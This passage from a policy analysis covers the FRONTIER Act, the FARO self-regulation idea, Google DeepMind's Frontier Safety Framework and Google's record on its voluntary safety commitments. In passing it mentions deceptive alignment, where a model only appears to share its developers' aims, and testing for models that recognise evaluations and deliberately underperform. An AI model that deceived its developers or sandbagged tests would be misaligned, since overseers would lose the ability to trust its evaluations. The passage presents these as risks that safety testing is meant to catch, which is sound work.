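The Institute for Law & AI, a research group, argued that Congress should not pass the draft, but that a similar bill with narrower preemption and stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step. Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July, moved in that direction. The table follows the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Revenue and spending cover the previous three years, and each tier also includes the duties of the tiers listed above it.

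| Developer | Threshold | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | A model trained on more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; undergo a yearly independent audit |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Retain a licensed verifier to judge whether its safeguards are adequate |

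Google would almost certainly fall in the top tier. The verifier would assess whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, a substantive question that Google's plan would postpone. The developer would also have to publish the audit and verification reports, with redactions. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day.

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk has to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, so a single weakness might not qualify. In the example above, a verifier who saw such a risk in the faulty safeguards would have 72 hours to refer the case to the Secretary. A provisional order would last at most 45 days, and a final order 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it based on a new finding.

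Google's plan defines a frontier model better than the bill does. The bill lets officials raise the computing threshold but not lower it, the same weakness as in SB 1047's cost threshold.

The July bill would preempt some state law by barring states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets, which suggests that the word "new" does not spare existing laws. States would keep general laws, child protection rules and rules on how people use AI.

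Preemption could also take effect before the federal duties, because the bill sets no delayed start date for it but gives large developers at least a year to publish frameworks and arrange audits. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which praised the bill overall, asked that state laws stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticized the bill for giving whistleblowers no channel to report violations.

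Google has made no known public statement on either bill, and its white paper does not mention the June draft. *What They're Saying*, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, includes praise for the FRONTIER Act from nine organizations, none of them an AI developer. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction".

The closest thing to a Google view is a statement from TechNet, which lists Walker on its executive council. TechNet cautiously welcomed the June draft as a way to advance the discussion of national rules and avoid conflicting state ones. The statement doesn't commit Google to the draft or to the bill that followed.

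The bill has since moved away from what the industry wanted. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that on 19 November Trahan published an outline of a rewrite that would set minimum federal standards and keep more protective state laws in force, but had not released the full text. The Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA) estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. But about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and the figure depends on the association's own assumptions. It is very weak evidence of the cost of three frontier safety laws.

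In September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) still listed the bill as pending in committee. If Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress.

### Would the industry be regulating itself?

A regulator that depends on its members for money, expertise and board members may be reluctant to punish them. FINRA faces this problem too, but it has thousands of member firms. A FARO might have fewer than ten, and each would supply a large part of its budget and know far more about its own models than the FARO did. Google also suggested drawing on guidelines from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group it helped found.

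Google's answer is federal oversight, including an "ultimate veto" for the supervising agency, and independent directors on the board. How much these would help depends on details Google left out. Google also models its proposal on the board that oversees company auditors, where federal law allows only two of the five members to be accountants. A similar limit would let a FARO use the industry's expertise without giving the industry control. The FRONTIER Act is stricter and requires verifiers to show that they are independent of AI companies before they get a license.

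Confidential audits have a reasonable purpose, since a report might describe a working attack or reveal trade secrets, and developers may be franker with an auditor who won't publish what they say. Security justifies keeping parts of an audit secret, but it's a weak reason to withhold all of it. If the whole audit were secret, customers and independent researchers couldn't tell a good result from a bad one, or notice if the FARO was ignoring repeated failures. The FRONTIER Act would let companies redact sensitive passages, require them to explain the redactions, and give federal officials the full report on request.

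Neither the FARO nor the Standards Body would deal with biased hiring software, fraud or a chatbot that harms a child. Google argues that these problems need different expertise and that anything illegal without AI is already illegal with it. In the white paper, however, it asked for federal rules requiring a chatbot to tell children that it is not a person and to direct users who mention self-harm to crisis services. It also supported mandatory watermarks on AI-generated media. Google would adapt current law for most other everyday uses, but it acknowledges that AI raises new questions about how to determine intent and assign responsibility, and victims would have to wait for courts or legislators to answer them.

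### What had come of it by December 2026

The federal government has so far relied on executive action and voluntary promises. In June, President Trump ordered a voluntary system for developers to give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release, the same period that Hassabis later proposed. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the system has worked more like licensing. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but that same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. The FRONTIER Act would limit such actions by making its emergency orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk.

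On 29 September, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. *What's In A Name?* (2026), a note by the law firm Arnold & Porter, describes it as a set of voluntary commitments. On 3 December, Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reported that Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December.

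This resembles the first stage of Google's plan in that it has outside auditors and no stated power to block a release, but it has no FARO to receive the reports. The timetable is also a little backward, because minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors.

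## Do these positions fit Google DeepMind's safety commitments?

When Google opposed SB 1047, it had already promised to do much of what the bill required. It had told the White House, and then an international summit, that it would test its most capable models for severe risks, and Google DeepMind had published a policy for doing so. No law enforced these promises, and Google still wanted such testing to be voluntary in 2025. The next year, it proposed making several of its own promises binding on the whole industry.

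### What Google promised

In July 2023, Google and six other companies made voluntary commitments to the White House. They agreed to have both their own staff and outside experts test new models before release for dangers such as help with biological weapons and cyberattacks. They also agreed to protect unreleased model weights, share information about risks, and publish a report on each significant new model, including the safety tests they had run. The companies meant the commitments to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues, so they evidently expected some law to follow.

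In May 2024, Google signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts sixteen original signatories and four later ones, and reports that twelve of the twenty had published a safety policy by December 2025. Each company agreed to assess its models before deploying them, define the level of risk it would not tolerate, and explain what part governments and other outsiders played in its assessments. Each also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level.

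Google DeepMind had published the first version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* four days before the summit opened. It set thresholds for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research. Google DeepMind (2024) described the risks as "beyond the reach of present-day models" and aimed to have the policy fully working by early 2025. An update in February 2025 dealt with deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims. That September, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced a third version, which also covered harmful manipulation. The current version, 3.1, dates from 17 April 2026.

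Google itself signed the White House and Seoul commitments, so any conflict between those commitments and its lobbying is an inconsistency in Google's own position, not just a disagreement between Google and Google DeepMind.

### How the Framework works

Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) centers on "critical capability levels", the points at which a model could contribute to severe harm without safeguards. A model reaches the level for biological and similar weapons if its help to people with low or medium resources would add expected harm on a severe scale. It reaches the highest level for AI research if it can fully automate the work of any Google team trying to improve AI capabilities, at about the same cost. Google also tracks lower levels, where the harm would be significant but not severe. Google does not quantify "severe", whereas SB 1047 set its threshold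 at mass casualties or $500 million of damage.

Google tests how close a new frontier model is to each critical level before the model's first external release. It sets alert thresholds slightly below those levels so that it gets a warning before a model reaches a critical level between rounds of testing. Later versions of the same model need a full assessment only if Google judges that they have improved enough to undermine its earlier reasoning. Small releases to trusted testers can go ahead without a full assessment.

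Google then applies security measures, which protect the model's weights from theft or tampering, and deployment measures, which limit what users can do with the model. Deployment measures include training the model to refuse requests, monitoring its use and closing accounts. If a model reaches a critical level, Google also prepares a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

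"The appropriate governance function", which Google does not identify, decides whether to release. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* page describes an internal review council co-chaired by its chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, and its vice president for responsibility, Helen King. It is unclear whether this council has the final say or Google executives could overrule it.

Google may also take competitors' models into account. Suppose its tests showed that a model could guide someone through a difficult step in making a pathogen, but a rival had already released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards. Google could then conclude that its own release would add little risk. This is reasonable for a single release, but if every developer reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them. SB 1047 would also have let a court compare developers, but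 it would have compared their safety protocols, and only as one of four factors.

Google partly acknowledges the problem in the Framework, where it wrote that its safeguards would protect society effectively only if all relevant organizations provided similar protection. That is a good argument for binding rules, since a voluntary policy can't make competitors provide that protection.

### The duties compared

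The table covers 2025 and 2026. In 2024, Google opposed SB 1047 as a whole, and the small part of its letter that is public doesn't address the duties one by one.

| Duty | What Google promises or does | What SB 1047 would have required | Google on making it law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | Tests new frontier models before general release | Tests before release; no release at an unreasonable risk | 2025: voluntary tests led by government. 2026: developers attest to their testing; outside tests of models may follow |
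| Publishing a safety policy | Has published the Framework since May 2024 | A public protocol, with redactions, that the developer must follow | 2025: no such duty proposed. 2026: yes, for every frontier developer |
| Outside audit | Uses outside testers; has agreed to hire an outside auditor | A yearly audit, published with redactions | 2025: no such duty proposed. 2026: yearly, procedural and confidential |
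| Incident reporting | Aims to tell governments if a model poses a serious unmitigated risk | A report to the attorney general within 72 hours | 2025: no such duty proposed. 2026: yes, without details |
| Whistleblower protection | No promise in the Framework | No silencing of staff; an anonymous internal channel | No position in either year's document |
| Liability for harm | No promise | Damages, and fines after harm or an imminent threat | 2025: none for misuse by others. 2026: no position for frontier models |

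Google's practice comes closest to SB 1047 on testing. Under both the bill and the Framework, the developer runs the tests and makes the first judgment about whether the remaining risk is acceptable. SB 1047 would have let the attorney general challenge that judgment in court, but nobody outside Google can overrule it under the Framework.

In 2025, Google supported testing, security guidelines and model cards only as voluntary measures. The following year, it accepted that a frontier developer should have to publish a safety framework, follow it and attest that it has. It also accepted incident reporting in principle. Its position on audits is less clear, since the white paper leaves open whether they would be compulsory.

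Google has resisted liability more plainly than any other duty. It has not withdrawn its 2025 position that developers should not be held responsible for other people's misuse. Its silence on whistleblowers is harder to interpret, since a company can leave something out of a policy paper without opposing it. But a federal law based only on Google's proposals would include no whistleblower protections or compensation for victims.

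### Has Google kept its promises?

The main dispute concerns Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google made freely available on 25 March 2025 as an "experimental" model, without publishing any safety results. PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, by a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development, sets out what followed:

- On 3 April, Google's head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch that there was no model card because the release was experimental.
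- On 9 April, a spokesperson told *Fortune* that Google had tested the model internally before release, but did not answer questions about whether the UK AI Security Institute had been involved.
- On 16 April, 22 days after the release, Google published a model card that did not mention outside testing.
- On 28 April, Google added a reference to "third party external testers", without naming them.

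PauseAI accused Google of violating the spirit of its Seoul promise to assess models before deployment, and of explicitly violating its promise to explain how outsiders were involved. The first charge is fairly weak, because Google had promised to assess the model before deployment, not to publish the results by then, and it said it had done the testing. The second is stronger, because although a developer could have kept the promise by saying that no government took part, mentioning an unnamed group of testers explains very little.

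The late model card is even less consistent with the White House commitments, in which Google promised a public report on each significant new model. Those commitments set no deadline, so a report three weeks late did not clearly break them. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), updated in May, said that a detailed technical report would follow once the 2.5 series became generally available. Waiting makes sense for a prototype that a few testers are using, but less so when anyone can use the model, because the risk comes from access, whatever the release is called. SB 53 now requires a report with each new model, so a developer that repeated the delay would probably break California law.

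Google has since been quicker to publish. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* came out in November 2025, the same month as the model. Newsom had signed SB 53 two months earlier, though it had not yet taken effect, so both the criticism and the coming law may have contributed to the improvement.

Outside reviewers have given the Framework itself mediocre marks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' policies on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Google DeepMind came fifth with 20%, against a median of 18% and a top score of 34% for Anthropic. It was the only company to cover all four risk areas the researchers suggested: cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation and automated AI research. But it scored 12% on governance, the third-lowest result, and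 lost marks for discretionary wording such as "may be updated if deemed necessary".

These scores are harsh partly by design, since AI risk management is much younger than aviation safety. Stelling and colleagues also judged what companies had written rather than what they did, and they scored Google before version 3.1. In that version, Google added a short passage on governance, saying it had clearly defined responsibilities but not who held them.

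SB 53 allows penalties when a company breaks its own policy, which makes vague wording in that policy matter more. It is hard to prove that a company failed to do what it "deemed necessary". The procedural audits that Google proposes would have the same weakness, because auditors can only check specific commitments.

The other main assessment comes from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. The institute gave Google DeepMind a C in July 2026, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) lists Google DeepMind's score as 2.01, behind Anthropic at 2.66 and OpenAI at 2.28. The grades depend heavily on the judgment of the institute's panel, so the ranking is more informative than the exact scores.

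The panel also said that Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development if their models approached dangerous thresholds. Version 3.1 partly supports this. Google promises not to release a model externally until it judges the risk acceptable, but it can keep developing a model with inadequate safeguards against misuse as long as it considers the weights secure. This is weaker than a promise to stop, but it might still be compatible with the Seoul commitment, because a model that stays inside the company poses less risk of misuse.

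The most recent test is Gemini 4 Argon, which Google announced on 30 September 2026. The headline of Riley (2026), *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders*, indicates that defenders got the model first. Google opened it to everyone on 13 October. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) outlined the company's approach to safety and security for the model the same day.

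Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is more than 90 pages long. It includes independent external testing for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, and examines whether the model can recognize a test and deliberately underperform. Google also found that AI was not significantly accelerating its AI research from end to end, though some parts were becoming automated, with humans still involved. This finding matters for the Framework because one of its critical levels is a substantial acceleration of AI progress.

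Unlike the first Gemini 2.5 Pro model card, the report covers outside testing, though it remains Google's own account of its own model.

### Why did Google's position change?

Google's position may hardly have changed. The company may have accepted the substance of SB 1047 all along and objected only to letting a state write the rules and to being held liable for other people's misuse. The dates support this, since Google promised in 2023 to test for dangerous capabilities and Google DeepMind published its Framework before the California legislature passed the bill. A company could sincerely believe in testing and still fear fifty sets of state rules, or a jury deciding afterward what counted as reasonable care. On this reading, the 2026 white paper would be the federal version of what Google had been doing voluntarily.

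The 2025 submission is the main problem for this explanation. Google was writing to the federal government, so a state regulator was not a concern, and it could have asked for mandatory testing without new liability. It asked for voluntary testing instead. SB 53 is also a problem. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, described the bill as codifying voluntary commitments that Google and other companies had already made. The bill added no liability for harm caused by AI, so it should have been easy for Google to endorse if liability had been its main objection to SB 1047. If state authority was the main objection, it is odd that Google now says it has supported state laws.

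A less charitable explanation is that Google favors rules that are voluntary or that the industry helps to write. This fits nearly everything Google has proposed, from voluntary tests in 2025 to confidential audits and industry board seats in 2026. Under the Framework, Google also sets the thresholds, runs the tests and decides whether the result is acceptable.

But this explanation can't account for everything in the white paper. Google asked for federal rules on how chatbots treat children, which would bind Gemini and leave much less to the industry's discretion. It also accepted that a federal agency should be able to veto the FARO's decisions. Its support for mandatory watermarks is weaker evidence that it is willing to be regulated, because it already makes a watermarking system, SynthID. If Google simply wanted rules that followed industry practice, it should have been happy to endorse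 SB 53 publicly. The explanation is also a little too easy to confirm, since almost any workable rule for frontier models will need some help from the people who build them.

A preference for industry-shaped rules also doesn't explain why Google proposed a regulator in 2026 and not in 2025. Google's own explanation, that the models had become more dangerous, fits the timing better. In 2024, Google DeepMind thought existing models did not yet pose the severe risks. Two years later, Google wrote in the white paper that recent advances in cybersecurity and biology "have highlighted the need for appropriate safeguards". Google's conduct changed too. Version 3.1 added a lower threshold for weapons risks and recommended stronger security against insiders and well-resourced criminals, and Google gave cyber defenders a head start with Argon.

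But regulation also became more likely between the two documents, as three state legislatures passed frontier safety laws and members of Congress drafted a federal bill with compulsory audits. That would have given even a company that cared only about its own costs good reason to stop arguing for voluntary rules and start proposing rules it could accept. Growing danger probably did affect Google's thinking, but the timing alone isn't enough to distinguish its effect from that of the growing likelihood of regulation.

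Greater danger does not explain what Google left out either. If a model can help someone make a weapon, it matters more that an employee can report a skipped test and that victims can recover damages, yet Google proposed nothing on either. Greater danger is also hard to reconcile with the looser promises on pausing development, which Google should have wanted to strengthen as its models approached the thresholds.
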